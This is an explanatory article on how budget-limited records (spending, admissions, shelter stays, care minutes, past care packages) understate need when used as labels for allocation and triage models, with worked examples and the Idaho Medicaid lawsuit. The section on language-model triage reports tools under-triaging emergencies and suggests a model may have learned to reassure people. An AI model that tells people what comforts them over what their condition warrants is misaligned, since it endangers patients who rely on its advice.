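Many combinations of under- and over-provision could produce the $1,801 difference. White patients may have received the right amount of care and Black patients $1,801 too little. Both groups may have received too little, with White patients $2,000 short and Black patients $3,801 short. Or Black patients may have received the right amount and White patients $1,801 of care they did not need. Only the first two cases involve under-provision bias, and the data cannot distinguish them from the third.

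This hardly affects who gets a place, but it would matter if a hospital used the same predictions to decide how many nurses the programme needs. The simulation also doesn't test whether 3% is the right share of patients to enrol.

The replacement label may also underestimate need, because it counts only diagnosed chronic conditions. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went unrecorded, the true gap is larger than the study found.

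### When an extra feature makes the choice worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when a model is trained on a poor label, giving it more information can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. A developer therefore cannot assume that more information will compensate for using spending as a measure of need.

Suppose 200 patients each have two recorded conditions. Half live near a hospital, and each of them needs $4,000 of care a year and gets all of it. The other half live far away and see a doctor less often, so they are usually sicker than nearby patients with the same number of recorded conditions. Each of them needs $5,000 of care a year and gets $3,000.

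| | Need | Spending (the label) | Prediction without distance | Prediction with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the hospital | $4,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 | $4,000 |
| Far from the hospital | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 | $3,000 |

If distance is one of its features, the model predicts spending perfectly. But if a programme has 100 places, all of them go to people who live nearby, who need less. Without distance, all the patients have the same score, and drawing lots would give about half the places to those who live far away.

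Both models predict $3,500 on average, while average need is $4,500. Adding or dropping a feature changes how the shortfall is distributed among people, but the average shortfall remains $1,000 because each model's predictions have the same average as the label.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version. Let X be the features already in the model and Z the feature under consideration. Suppose that among people with the same X, Z rises with the label but falls with need, or the reverse. If the prediction is also linear in Z, leaving Z out gives a smaller mean squared error against need. When the label differs from need only by independent random noise, the usual advice to include more features holds.

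They tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They compared a model that used all 150 available predictors with one that used only the 128 describing current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. Both models still predicted cost. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

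The rule is useful where no better label is available, but it is hard to apply. A developer can calculate how Z relates to the label, but can't tell how Z relates to need without some knowledge of need itself. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group of people or, if that isn't possible, testing the choice of features under a range of plausible assumptions.

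### Sharing a health budget between areas

The public sector still uses models trained on cost. England's National Health Service divides most of its money among regional bodies called integrated care boards, and the formula for 2026/27 estimates need from past use of services. The formula uses regression and does not score individual patients, although its largest part starts from individual records.

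NHS England's *Technical guide to allocation formulae and convergence for 2026/27 allocations* (2025) sets out the steps for hospital care. Analysts added up what each person registered with a family doctor cost in 2018/19, using standard prices. They then modelled that cost on age, earlier diagnoses, household type, local deprivation and other characteristics. The resulting weights give each area a "weighted population", which is larger if its people are older or sicker. After further adjustments for local prices and other unavoidable costs, an area's target is

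national budget × (area's weighted population ÷ England's weighted population)

The analysts knew that people use more care where there is more of it. Their model therefore includes supply variables, such as travel time to hospital, waiting times and numbers of beds. When they calculate the weights, they set these variables to the national average for every area. An area then does not lose money when a lack of hospitals leads its residents to make fewer visits.

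This corrects for differences in supply between areas, but not for differences in use among people with the same illness and the same hospital nearby, which is what happened in the American study. For example, two areas might have equal populations and equal supply. People in the poorer area need £1,200 of care each but use only £1,000, because they cannot take time off work for appointments. People in the richer area need and use £1,000 each. The regression estimates equal need, so each area gets half the money, although the poorer area should get 54.5% based on need.

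NHS England acknowledges that a use-based method may not capture unmet need, and it distributes part of the money according to avoidable mortality. Its *Review of the health inequalities adjustment to the CCG funding formulae* (2022) defines avoidable mortality as deaths before 75 from an agreed list of avoidable causes. This health inequalities adjustment covers 10.2% of the formula for core services, 15% for primary care and 5% for specialised services. NHS England's *Response to feedback on the specialised services allocation methodology* justifies the adjustment partly by citing some evidence that the modelling misses some of the health burden of disadvantage.

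The size of the adjustment has no such basis. The independent committee that advises on the formula could not make an evidence-based recommendation, and the three percentages are judgements about how much each service can do about unmet need and health inequalities. In the two-area example, the poorer area would have to receive about 95% of a 10.2% adjustment to reach its proper share, or 80% of a 15% one. A 5% adjustment would be too small even if the area received all of it.

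The guide also states that the formula measures relative need and is not meant to calculate an absolute level for any area. The government decides the national budget first. The formula would not reveal a shortage that affected every area equally.

### England's 2026 social care formula

Councils in England get part of their adult social care funding through a similar formula, which the government updated for the three financial years from April 2026. According to *Methodology for calculating local authority notional funding allocations for adult social care*, the formula distributes £900 million of one grant over that period. It does not affect total funding. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Technical Annex on the Adult Social Care Relative Needs Formula (ASC RNF)* warns that the results may look like estimates of absolute cost but are suitable only for relative comparisons.

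Teo, Vadean and Forder (2025), in *Revision of the Relative Need Formulae for Adult Social Care*, fitted regressions to the support that councils funded in some 12,000 to 13,000 small neighbourhoods. No recent figures were available at that level, so they used data from 2012–13 and rescaled each council's figures to match 2022–23. They acknowledge that this assumes support changed in the same way in every neighbourhood of a council over those ten years.

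Neighbourhoods with more people over 80 tend to have more care-home beds nearby, and people are more likely to enter a care home where there are beds. When Teo and colleagues accounted for the supply of beds and care workers, the weight on the over-80s in the care-home part of the older people's formula fell from 11.34 to 5.78, so roughly half of the apparent effect of age was due to supply.

They also compared neighbourhoods only within the same council. If a council gives everyone less because it is poor or interprets the rules strictly, that does not by itself make its residents look less needy. This safeguard fails if the council cuts most where need is greatest. Support then differs less between neighbourhoods than need does, and the formula gives too little weight to the characteristics that indicate high need.

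Two features of the labels could have the same effect. For community care, Teo's team lowered every value above the 99th percentile to the 99th percentile, a common way to limit the influence of outliers. This is censoring of the kind described earlier, although here the analysts imposed the cap and it affects only 1% of neighbourhoods. The data also include the number of people who received support but not how disabled they were, so two neighbourhoods with the same number of clients and the same mix of services have the same label even if one has much greater needs.

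All of this depends on the assumption that councils' decisions "accurately reflect and implicitly define the concept of need". This assumption resembles the finance director's argument that need is whatever the council decides to fund. Teo and colleagues accept that nobody can tell how much, if at all, the observed support differs from true need.

There is still a good case for using spending and service use to measure need. This method needs no agreed definition of an absolute level of need, and it draws on decisions about real people. If it understates need by the same proportion everywhere, each area's share of the total is unaffected. The main alternative, the normative approach, starts from the eligibility rules. Analysts would use a household survey to find people who cannot manage a given number of daily activities, have few assets and lack unpaid care, then estimate how many such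 people live in each neighbourhood. But the surveys leave out people in care homes, the rules are open to interpretation, and it is hard to measure whether a relative is willing and able to help. The two methods would give the same allocation if all their assumptions held. Teo's team sees the choice between them as a judgement about which method's assumptions fail less badly.

The shortfall appears to be uneven. *A Fairer Share of Not Enough* (2026), by the disability charity Leonard Cheshire, cites a London School of Economics estimate that 41% of older people in the most deprived fifth of areas have unmet care needs, compared with 19% in the least deprived. The figures measure how many people have unmet needs, not how many hours of care they lack. They also don't show how much of the gap is between councils, where the method offers some protection, and how much is between neighbourhoods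 within the same council, where it offers little.

A better formula still leaves people without care if total funding is too small. In November 2025 the president of the Association of Directors of Adult Social Services (ADASS, 2025) welcomed the new formula as "a crucial step forwards" but said that funding was still far from enough to meet the level of need.

### Paying insurers

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, faces a similar problem when it pays private insurers to cover its members. To discourage insurers from avoiding sick people, it pays more for members who are likely to be expensive. The payment formula is a regression of past medical spending on age, sex, diagnoses and some other characteristics. Unlike the English formulas, it sets a payment for each person, and an insurer may base its decisions about what care to offer partly on that payment.

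A payment formula fitted to past spending can perpetuate underspending. Suppose people with a chronic illness need $10,000 of care a year but get $8,000. The formula sets their payment at $8,000, insurers plan their services around that amount, and the next round of data shows $8,000 again. Bergquist, Layton, McGuire and Rose (2019), in *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods*, propose changing the spending data before fitting the regression to reflect desired rather than observed spending. They apply this method in Medicare to under-provision for people with chronic illnesses and to differences in care between richer and poorer areas.

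In the example, the analyst would replace $8,000 with $10,000 for everyone with the illness and leave the regression unchanged. The $10,000 has to come from outside the method, such as from a clinical standard, a better-served group or a political decision. The method also doesn't increase the total budget. If that total stays fixed and an equally large group of healthier members costs $4,000 each, scaling the new predictions to fit would reduce payments to $8,571 for each person with the illness and $3,429 for each of the others. Higher payments don't guarantee more care, because an insurer could keep the difference.

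### Shelter stays as a label for homelessness

Measuring need is even harder for local governments that try to prevent homelessness. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a machine-learning system, built with the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in Pennsylvania, that helps direct rental assistance through proactive outreach. To predict who will become homeless, a county needs records of who has become homeless before, and records of stays in its own shelters are among the easiest to find.

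A hypothetical county has 200 shelter beds. At the start of winter, 300 people lose their homes, and nobody who gets a bed leaves before spring. The records show 200 shelter stays. A model fitted to them will predict about 200 stays for a similar winter, so a manager who uses it to plan beds will conclude that the county has exactly enough. The number of beds caps the total number of stays, so 100 people who needed a bed are labeled 0 when they should be labeled 1. With home-care hours, by contrast, the cap reduces the amount of need recorded for an individual.

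Shelter records include only the people whom shelters admit. If most shelters take only single adults, families who lose their homes will seldom appear in the records. A model trained on those records will then rate families as low-risk, and a programme that follows its ranking will offer them less help with the rent. Opening a family shelter would raise their predicted risk in the next version of the model, even if no more families had lost their homes.

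Shelter stays can also overstate homelessness as a county defines it. A new shelter may attract people who would otherwise have slept on a friend's sofa. Whether they count as homeless depends on the county's definition, which can't be inferred from the shelter's records.

The English method of holding supply at the national average would not solve the problem, because the average area may also have too few beds. Records from nights when beds stood empty would be more informative, since the shelters probably turned away fewer people for lack of space. They would still miss anyone the shelters did not accept or who never asked for a bed. Obermeyer's team was able to compare spending with blood tests, but a county may have no record of someone who spent the winter in a car.

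## Recorded urgency and workload as measures of need

Hospital emergency departments, unlike homeless shelters, record some information about almost everyone who arrives. Triage nurses judge urgency before anyone has decided on treatment, so budgets should affect the urgency levels they record less than they affect spending. Research in crowded hospitals only partly supports this, and shortages sometimes raise the recorded levels instead of lowering them.

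More than 70% of American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) tested it on over five million visits. The index is a set of rules for sorting patients into five levels. Level I is for patients who need life-saving treatment at once, and level II is for others at high risk. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the patient will use: two or more for level III, one for level IV and none for level V. Blood tests, X-rays and intravenous fluids each count as one type, while tablets and crutches don't count.

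The lower three levels thus depend partly on what the hospital is likely to provide. Suppose a patient would get a blood test and an ultrasound during the day, but the hospital has nobody to do ultrasounds at night. A nurse who correctly predicts the night-time care would choose level IV instead of level III, although the patient's condition is the same.

### What triage models learn to predict

Developers of machine-learning triage models use the triage level a nurse assigns, hospital admission, intensive care and death as labels. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage* (2026), a review, lists models that predict a red, yellow or green triage category, hospital admission, critical illness, or an emergency department stay of under four hours.

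Hospital admission remains a popular label. Konieczka, Żukowska-Karolak and Kłosiewicz (2026), in *Initial Emergency Department Triage Narratives for Predicting Hospital Admission*, fitted regressions to 51,735 visits to test whether triage notes help predict recorded admission. Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, also predict admission, and criticise earlier models for neglecting operational factors. Recorded admission is the right label for a manager who wants to know how many beds to prepare tonight. It becomes a proxy only when someone uses the prediction to judge how much care a patient needs.

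Comparing models with nurses can hide the difference between predicting admission and judging urgency. In one study in the review, a model ranked children by their chance of admission far better than the Korean triage scale for children did, scoring 0.943 against 0.680 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the developers had trained the model to predict admission, while the scale is for deciding who should be seen first. If full wards had kept some sick children out, correctly predicting that those children would not be admitted would also have raised the model's score.

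### Intensive care depends on free beds

The clearest evidence that capacity affects one of these labels comes from 48 British hospitals. In *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care*, Harris, Singer and colleagues (2018) followed 12,380 deteriorating ward patients assessed by a critical care doctor or outreach team. The assessors recorded the level of care they recommended. Harris and colleagues compared patients by how many critical care beds were free at the time of assessment.

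| | No free bed | One free bed | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed | 988 | 1,353 | 10,039 |
| Average severity score | 15.2 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Assessor recommended critical care | 35.8% | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| Unit admitted the patient | 25.0% | 31.4% | 37.6% |
| Patient died without critical care | 9.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |

When the unit was full, patients were as ill as at other times and assessors recommended critical care about as often, but admissions fell by a third. The share of recommended patients who never got critical care doubled, from 25% to 50%. Admission as a label therefore reflects bed availability here, while the recommendation shows little sign of doing so.

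The patients who missed out on the care probably needed it. Harris and colleagues used chance variation in free beds as a natural experiment and estimated that prompt admission cut deaths within 90 days by 16 percentage points among patients recommended for admission. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 31 points.

Full units were uncommon, though, so the effect on a model fitted to all the records would be much smaller than it may appear from the table. Units admitted about 36% of all patients, compared with 38% of those assessed when at least two beds were free. If 38% were the right rate, the model's estimates would be about two percentage points too low on average.

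The 38% figure may not be right. Britain had 6.6 adult critical care beds per 100,000 people, against a European average of 11.5. Doctors who are used to having few beds may recommend fewer patients for critical care every day of the year, and comparing days within the same hospitals would not reveal this.

A French study gives some reason to suspect that doctors' judgements of patients depend partly on how many beds are free. Robert, Coudroy and colleagues (2015), in *Influence of ICU-bed availability on ICU admission decisions*, divided ten intensive care units into two groups by how often they turned patients away for lack of a bed. Units with more room admitted 80.1% of the patients referred to them, and units with less room 61.6%. Part of that gap follows from how the researchers formed the groups, so the doctors' reasons for refusing patients are more informative. Doctors in the units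 with less room judged 9.0% of referred patients too sick to benefit, compared with 6.3% in the other units. Neither group had fixed criteria for that judgement. Robert and colleagues also cite a Canadian study in which "too sick to benefit" accounted for 14.9% of refusals when one bed was free and 8.5% when several were.

A shortage of beds may therefore change the recorded clinical opinion as well as the admission decision. A developer who cleaned the data by removing only the refusals marked "no bed" would leave these cases in, labelled as if intensive care had nothing to offer the patients. The opposite error is also possible. Robert and colleagues suspect that doctors with spare beds admit some patients who are too well or too sick to benefit. They found no significant difference in deaths between the two groups of units, but their study was too small to settle the matter.

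Other studies find weaker effects. *Association Among ICU Congestion, ICU Admission Decision, and Patient Outcomes* (Kim, Chan and colleagues, 2016) examined about 70,000 emergency admissions at 15 Californian hospitals and found that eligible patients were 9% less likely to enter intensive care when it was more than 90% full. *Critical care unit bed availability and postoperative outcomes* (Campbell, 2024) covers 19,491 surgical patients in 248 hospitals and reports that each free bed raised the odds of going straight to critical care by 4%. The hospital mattered far more than the number of free beds. The odds for two similar patients in two randomly chosen hospitals typically differed by a factor of three, equivalent to about 28 extra free beds at 4% each. A model trained on such records would mostly learn the admission habits of individual hospitals.

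Robert and colleagues mention a Hong Kong unit where bed availability was not significantly associated with decisions on 634 referrals. *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage*, a study from New York State, notes that in most earlier research a full unit explained only a small proportion of refusals. That proportion is based on the reasons doctors recorded, which the French and Canadian results make less trustworthy. The evidence that scarce beds lower intensive care admissions is good overall, but the size of the effect varies too much between places for a single figure to correct a model.

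A shortage can affect death as a label, even though no budget determines whether a hospital records a death. In the British data, deaths without critical care were more common when units were full, but the difference in all deaths within a week was too small to distinguish from chance (14.9% with no free bed, 13.9% with two or more). Death is also a flawed label because a patient whom intensive care saves gets the same label as one who was never in danger, so a model fitted to deaths will underestimate how much treatable patients need care.

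### Crowding can push recorded urgency up

*The Effects of Emergency Department Crowding on Triage and Hospital Admission Decisions* (Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that nurses chose more urgent levels when the department was busier, so shortages do not always lower recorded urgency. The study covered 65,065 visits to one American teaching hospital. Among patients of similar age, sex and race with the same main complaint, each additional patient in the department raised the odds of a level I or II rating by 1.1%. For a white woman aged 18 to 40 with abdominal pain, the chance of such a rating rose by about half as the department went from 25 patients to 70.

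Doctors also admitted more people when the department was crowded. *The effect of overcrowding in emergency departments on the admission rate* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports the same from 73,776 visits to a hospital in Seoul, where doctors admitted 21.6% of patients at the quietest times and 26.7% at the busiest. Adjusted for age, complaint and other differences, the odds of admission were 28% higher. The odds nearly doubled for patients in the least urgent triage category and did not change significantly for those in the two most urgent. The usual explanation is that an overloaded doctor can admit a borderline patient more quickly than arrange a safe discharge.

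However, crowding in the emergency department differs from a shortage of ward beds. Chen and colleagues also counted boarders, patients whom doctors have admitted but who are still waiting in the department for a bed. Adding that number to the model did not improve its predictions of triage levels or admissions. Jung and colleagues counted a patient as admitted regardless of how long she had waited. Where hospitals respond to full wards by making patients wait, the shortage lengthens waiting times but does not change the admission label.

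Manuals for the ESI and its Canadian counterpart warn staff against "triage drift", adjusting levels to suit how busy the department is. This drift may not happen everywhere. An earlier Australian study found no link between crowding and triage levels, though it divided days crudely into busy and not busy at 140 visits. In a Korean study, *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage*, the number of visits per hour was not associated with triage accuracy.

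### Over-triage in a large American hospital system

Sax and colleagues compared the urgency levels nurses assigned with the care patients went on to receive at 21 Kaiser Permanente Northern California emergency departments from 2016 to 2020. They estimated that nurses assigned too urgent a level to 28.9% of patients (over-triage) and a level that was not urgent enough to 3.3% (under-triage). Even among the more serious errors, over-triage was about six times as common as under-triage.

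To decide which level was right, five emergency doctors and three nurses agreed on a list of treatments and events, ranked by how critical they were. A program searched each patient's electronic record for these treatments and events and counted the types of resource used. It recorded under-triage if a level III patient needed a ventilator, and over-triage if a level II or III patient used fewer than two types of resource. Clinicians who checked 200 records without knowing the program's classification agreed with it 96% of the time.

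These results are strong evidence that nurses' levels don't generally understate need, but they don't show that the sickest patients are safe from under-triage. Most emergency department patients are not critically ill, so nurses have many more chances to over-triage than to under-triage. Of the patients who did need critical treatment, nurses rated only 65.9% as level I or II. A model fitted to these levels could overestimate urgency on average and still rate about a third of critically ill patients too low. Averages also hide differences between groups. After adjustment, Black patients were 18% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged and 5% more likely to be over-triaged.

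The standard depends partly on capacity because it consists of care that patients received. For example, intensive care admission counts as a critical event. If a full unit turned away a patient whom the nurse had rated correctly, the program might have classified the nurse's rating as too high.

A rough calculation suggests that missing intensive care admissions account for very little of the over-triage. Kim's 15 hospitals probably belonged to the same system as Sax's, since one of the researchers worked there. About a third of Kim's patients arrived when intensive care was congested, and congestion cut admissions by 9%, so about 3% of admissions would be missing. Sax's hospitals sent about 1.3% of emergency patients to intensive care. The missing admissions would therefore come to roughly 2,000 visits over the five years, compared with 1.5 million over-triaged visits.

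Resource counts could affect the estimate more, in either direction. A doctor who sees level III on the chart may order tests that she would have skipped for a level IV patient, which makes the nurse's level look right. Sax and colleagues suspect that over-triage has this effect, in which case the true over-triage rate is higher than 28.9%. A hurried doctor may instead skip a needed test, which makes a correct level look too urgent. The study also excluded patients who left before a clinician saw them. Long waits are a common reason to leave, so a shortage may have affected these patients most, and nobody recorded what care they needed.

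### Language models get the extremes wrong

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives the public advice, including how urgently to seek care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) presents what it calls the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 medical cases, varied each in 16 ways, and compared the tool's advice with the urgency three doctors had assigned. The tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on the cases in between.

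The 52% isn't evidence of one-sided error, though it is alarming for anyone having an emergency. "Emergency" is the most urgent category, so a tool can only misjudge an emergency by rating it too low, just as it can only misjudge a non-urgent case by rating it too high. A tool that tends to assign middle categories will make both mistakes. Whether it underestimates urgency on average depends on the mix of cases, and most mixes contain more minor complaints than emergencies.

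*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) found a similar pattern among nurses. It compared them with two language models, Grok 3 and ChatGPT 4o, on 1,505 children, using a doctor's rating as the standard. Nurses gave a less urgent level to 81 of the 129 children whom the doctor rated level II, and a more urgent level to 279 of the 572 rated level V. Nurses under-triaged most often, Grok 3 over-triaged most often, in 36.3% of cases, and ChatGPT 4o had the smallest average error. Both models are now old, but the result for nurses still matters to anyone who trains a model on nurses' triage levels. Under-triage was a serious problem in this hospital, whereas the typical error in California was over-triage.

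*Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department* describes a third comparison, in a study of 500 patients. The most accurate AI model under-triaged 42.6% of those in the most urgent category, while nurses under-triaged 3.4%.

None of this shows that the models underestimate need because shortages affected their training data. Developers train a language model on large amounts of general text and then adjust it with feedback on its answers, which is different from fitting a regression to one hospital's admissions. The model may send an emergency patient home because the description leaves out something a nurse would notice, or because it has learned to reassure people. To attribute the error to labels shaped by limited budgets, a researcher would have to show that the model learned from records in which a shortage had lowered the recorded need, and that its advice changes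 when it learns from better records.

### Turning care minutes into staffing weights

If a model underestimates everyone's need by the same amount, the order of a triage queue stays the same, but a staffing plan based on the model will provide too few staff. Analysts usually measure acuity with a time study, in which staff record how long they spend with each resident. The analysts then look for the characteristics that go with more time.

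Australia used this method to design the classification it uses to fund care homes. For *The Australian National Aged Care Classification (AN-ACC)*, Eagar, McNamee and colleagues (2019) collected data at 30 homes for a month each in 2018. About 1,600 staff carried barcode scanners. They scanned codes for the task and the resident when they started, and a stop code when they finished, which produced 315,029 records. Meanwhile, nurses from outside the homes assessed 1,877 residents for mobility, frailty, behaviour and other needs.

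The analysts then used a regression tree, a method that splits people repeatedly into groups whose care times are as similar as possible. The first split is by mobility. The result has 13 classes, which explain half of the variation in the cost of individual care, and the most expensive class costs five times as much as the cheapest. Each class has a weight:

weight of a class = average care cost in the class ÷ average care cost of all residents

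A weight of 1.2 means that residents in the class cost 20% more than average. The team had too little data on the class of people who enter a home for palliative care, so it relied on clinicians' advice instead.

American nursing homes have a longer history with such studies. Time records are the basis for the Resource Utilization Groups, which classify residents by how much staff time people like them receive. Regulators can add up the times for a home's residents to get its expected staffing, then compare that with the hours its staff worked. A home that matches its expected staffing gives its residents about as much time as similar residents got in the homes in the time study, which may not have been enough.

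### Missed care leaves no record

A barcode scanner records a task when someone begins it. Suppose a resident should walk with a helper for 20 minutes each afternoon to keep her strength, but nobody has time to help her. Nurses call this missed care. No one scans the task, so the database shows 20 minutes less care than she needs. An analyst using these records can't tell her apart from a resident who doesn't need the walk.

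How this affects the weights depends on which residents' care the staff cut. In the hypothetical home below, half the residents need 60 minutes of individual care a day and the other half need 180.

| | Minutes, lighter needs | Minutes, heavier needs | Weight, lighter needs | Weight, heavier needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care needed | 60 | 180 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Everyone gets 80% | 48 | 144 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
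| Staff skip the longest tasks | 60 | 120 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Staff neglect the more independent | 30 | 180 | 0.29 | 1.71 |

A uniform cut makes the minutes wrong but leaves the weights right, as it would the shares in the English formulas. The wrong minutes may do little harm in a funding formula because, as Eagar and colleagues stress, the government sets the price separately. They do harm if someone uses them as a staffing standard. In the other two cases the weights are also wrong, and money shifts towards the residents whose care the staff protected.

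The scanner data cannot show which of these cases is closest to Australia in 2018. Eagar and colleagues chose homes by region, ownership and size so that the sample would resemble the sector. If the sector was short of staff, data from a representative sample would reflect that shortage. A national inquiry into Australian aged care called its 2019 interim report *Neglect*, which makes it hard to assume that typical care was adequate.

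The scanners also missed some individual care because the study treated all night-shift work as shared equally among residents. A resident's nightly wandering therefore adds nothing to the weight of her class.

Eagar and colleagues criticise the previous funding scheme for prescribing which activities it would pay for, which led homes to concentrate on those activities. Some of the time that staff scanned in 2018 may therefore reflect the old payment rules and overstate what residents needed.

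Hospital software that calculates acuity automatically from electronic records saves nurses from scoring patients, but the developer still has to choose a label for the software to predict. Logged hours are limited by the number of nursing hours on the rota, and counts of charted tasks may drop on a short-staffed shift because nurses write less down, as the case managers in Quebec did. A score fitted to either measure could therefore fall on the shifts when patients wait longest. An independent observer's list of the care that patients should have received would avoid this problem but would cost much more.

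### Learning only from good wards

The Safer Nursing Care Tool, which English hospitals use to set staffing, offers a partial remedy. Ward staff assign each patient a dependency level, and each level has a multiplier that converts the number of patients into a number of nurses. The developers reportedly took the multipliers only from wards that met a quality standard.

Suppose patients at one level need 6 hours of nursing a day. Half of the wards provide 6 hours, and the other half are short of staff and provide 4.5. The average over all wards is 5.25 hours, an eighth too low. If the short-staffed wards are excluded because they fail the quality standard, the average is the correct 6 hours.

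This works only if the standard covers the care patients are missing. An inspection that checks only medicines and falls may pass a ward where nobody has time to help patients walk or to talk to them, and the multipliers will then leave out that time. If the shortage is so widespread that hardly any ward meets the standard, the hospital service has to either lower the standard or base the multipliers on too few wards.

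Selection can also make the estimate worse, because patients at the same level still differ and some wards get the harder ones. Suppose patients need 5 hours on half of the wards and 7 on the other half, but no ward can provide more than 6. The wards with easier patients give 5 hours and pass, while the others give 6, an hour too little, and fail. The true average need is 6 hours. The average care given is 5.5 hours across all wards, but only 5 on the wards that passed. Discarding the wards that failed has removed the neediest patients, just as discarding capped records did for home care. Before relying on the wards that passed, an analyst would need to check that their patients are as dependent as those on the wards that failed, using an assessment that doesn't depend on how much care patients received.

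## Past care packages as measures of need: home-care and disability budgets

Home-care programmes usually assess what each person can and cannot do, separately from any record of the care they received. But the agency still has to decide how much money to allot for each answer on the assessment form, such as being unable to dress or bathe alone. Developers often derive these amounts from the care packages that earlier applicants got.

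### How a budget tool is calibrated

A budget tool is a formula that turns assessment answers into a sum of money. Developers commonly calibrate these formulas in the steps below, and past rationing can affect nearly every step.

1. Collect records of people who already have a package. People on a waiting list have no package, so they drop out, as do people whom the agency refused.
2. Score each person's assessment. If the form covers only the needs that the agency has been willing to fund, other needs add nothing to the score.
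3. Fit a regression of package cost on the scores. Package cost is the label, so any cuts that a funding panel made will lower the formula's estimates. A need that the agency never paid for will show no relationship with cost, and the developer will probably drop it as statistically insignificant.
4. Apply the formula to everyone, including new applicants.
5. Scale the results if they add up to more than the money available, for instance by multiplying every budget by 0.9.
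6. Refit the formula a year or two later on newer packages, which by then the formula itself has limited.

Suppose the care a person needs costs £1,000 a year for each point on the form. A funding panel has been paying the first £10,000 in full and half of anything above that. A regression on the resulting packages gives

budget = £5,000 + £500 × score

| Score | Cost of care needed | Past package | Formula | After scaling by 0.9 |
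|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £9,000 |
| 20 | £20,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 | £13,500 |
| 30 | £30,000 | £20,000 | £20,000 | £18,000 |

The formula matches every past package exactly, so it is perfect by the usual statistical tests, but it gives a person with 30 points a third less than their care costs. Scaling then takes £1,000 from the person with 10 points, whose old package was right. Someone with 5 points would get too much, £7,500 before scaling, because the panel's cuts made the formula's line too flat.

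AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), which summarises a workshop of lawyers and researchers, warns that many American states adopt a tool fitted to another state's historical data and so carry over that state's underfunding. This is plausible, but the report gives no figures on how often it happens or how much money it costs.

### Bad records in Idaho

Lawsuits in Idaho, Arkansas and West Virginia forced officials to explain their allocation tools in court. All three cases concern Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Medicaid lets states pay for home care for disabled people who would otherwise qualify for a place in an institution.

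Idaho built its tool in-house as a linear regression. It starts from a fixed sum, called the constant, and adds or subtracts an amount for each assessment answer. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in *K.W. v. Armstrong* gives the example of a claimant, K.C., whose constant for 2011–12 was $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, then made further adjustments to reach her budget for the year.

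In July 2011 the state changed the formula's constant, variables and weights, and many people's budgets fell, according to a case summary on the legal site Midpage. Some budgets fell by as much as 42%, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article on the website of IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

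The records behind the tool were badly flawed. Analysts began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as clearly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. One record showed a budget of $24 million, and 243 had obviously incomplete totals for paid claims. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set, and one region of the state had too few.

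While a small sample need not bias budgets in either direction, incomplete claims bias them downward, because a missing bill can only lower the recorded cost of a person's care. The analysts caught the obvious cases, but the District Court in Idaho reasoned that so many known errors implied unknown ones. If some of the 733 records were also missing bills, the tool was trained on labels that were too low for a reason unrelated to rationing.

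Idaho officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. The state replied that the average participant used less than the authorised budget. The court correctly answered that hundreds of people could still have inadequate budgets. The state's argument also has a more basic flaw, because participants had to keep their care plans within the budget. They normally could not spend more, so average use was bound to be at or below the average budget, even if most people needed more.

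In the same case, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered under an earlier process, which the state later abolished. The percentage may overstate how often the tool set budgets too low, because the people who sought reconsideration may have been mostly those with the lowest budgets for their needs.

The remaining appeal route used a narrower standard than the programme itself. Under Idaho's rules, the programme was meant to give people the greatest possible independence and a better quality of life. But a 2011 state law allowed reviewers to raise a budget only for "health and safety", which neither the law nor the department defined. A man whose budget kept him safe but was too small for him ever to leave the house would have had no clear ground for an increase. Budgets approved on appeal would therefore also be poor labels for a model meant to predict need under the programme's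 own standard.

In March 2016 the court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits. This violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. The court told the state to plan improvements to the tool, test it regularly, define "health and safety" and let people use their scored assessment booklets as evidence. It criticized the tool's bad records and lack of testing, but did not examine whether spending in 2009 and 2010 had been enough to meet people's needs.

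The parties settled the same year. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that brought the case, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the state still has not put a fair replacement into use. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official, to speed up the work.

### Fixed hours and lost data in Arkansas

Until the end of 2015, Arkansas sent a nurse to visit each person and decide how many hours of help they should get. From January 2016 the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but a rule-based program used the answers to put the person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. The groups came from the Resource Utilization Groups system, which American nursing homes also use.

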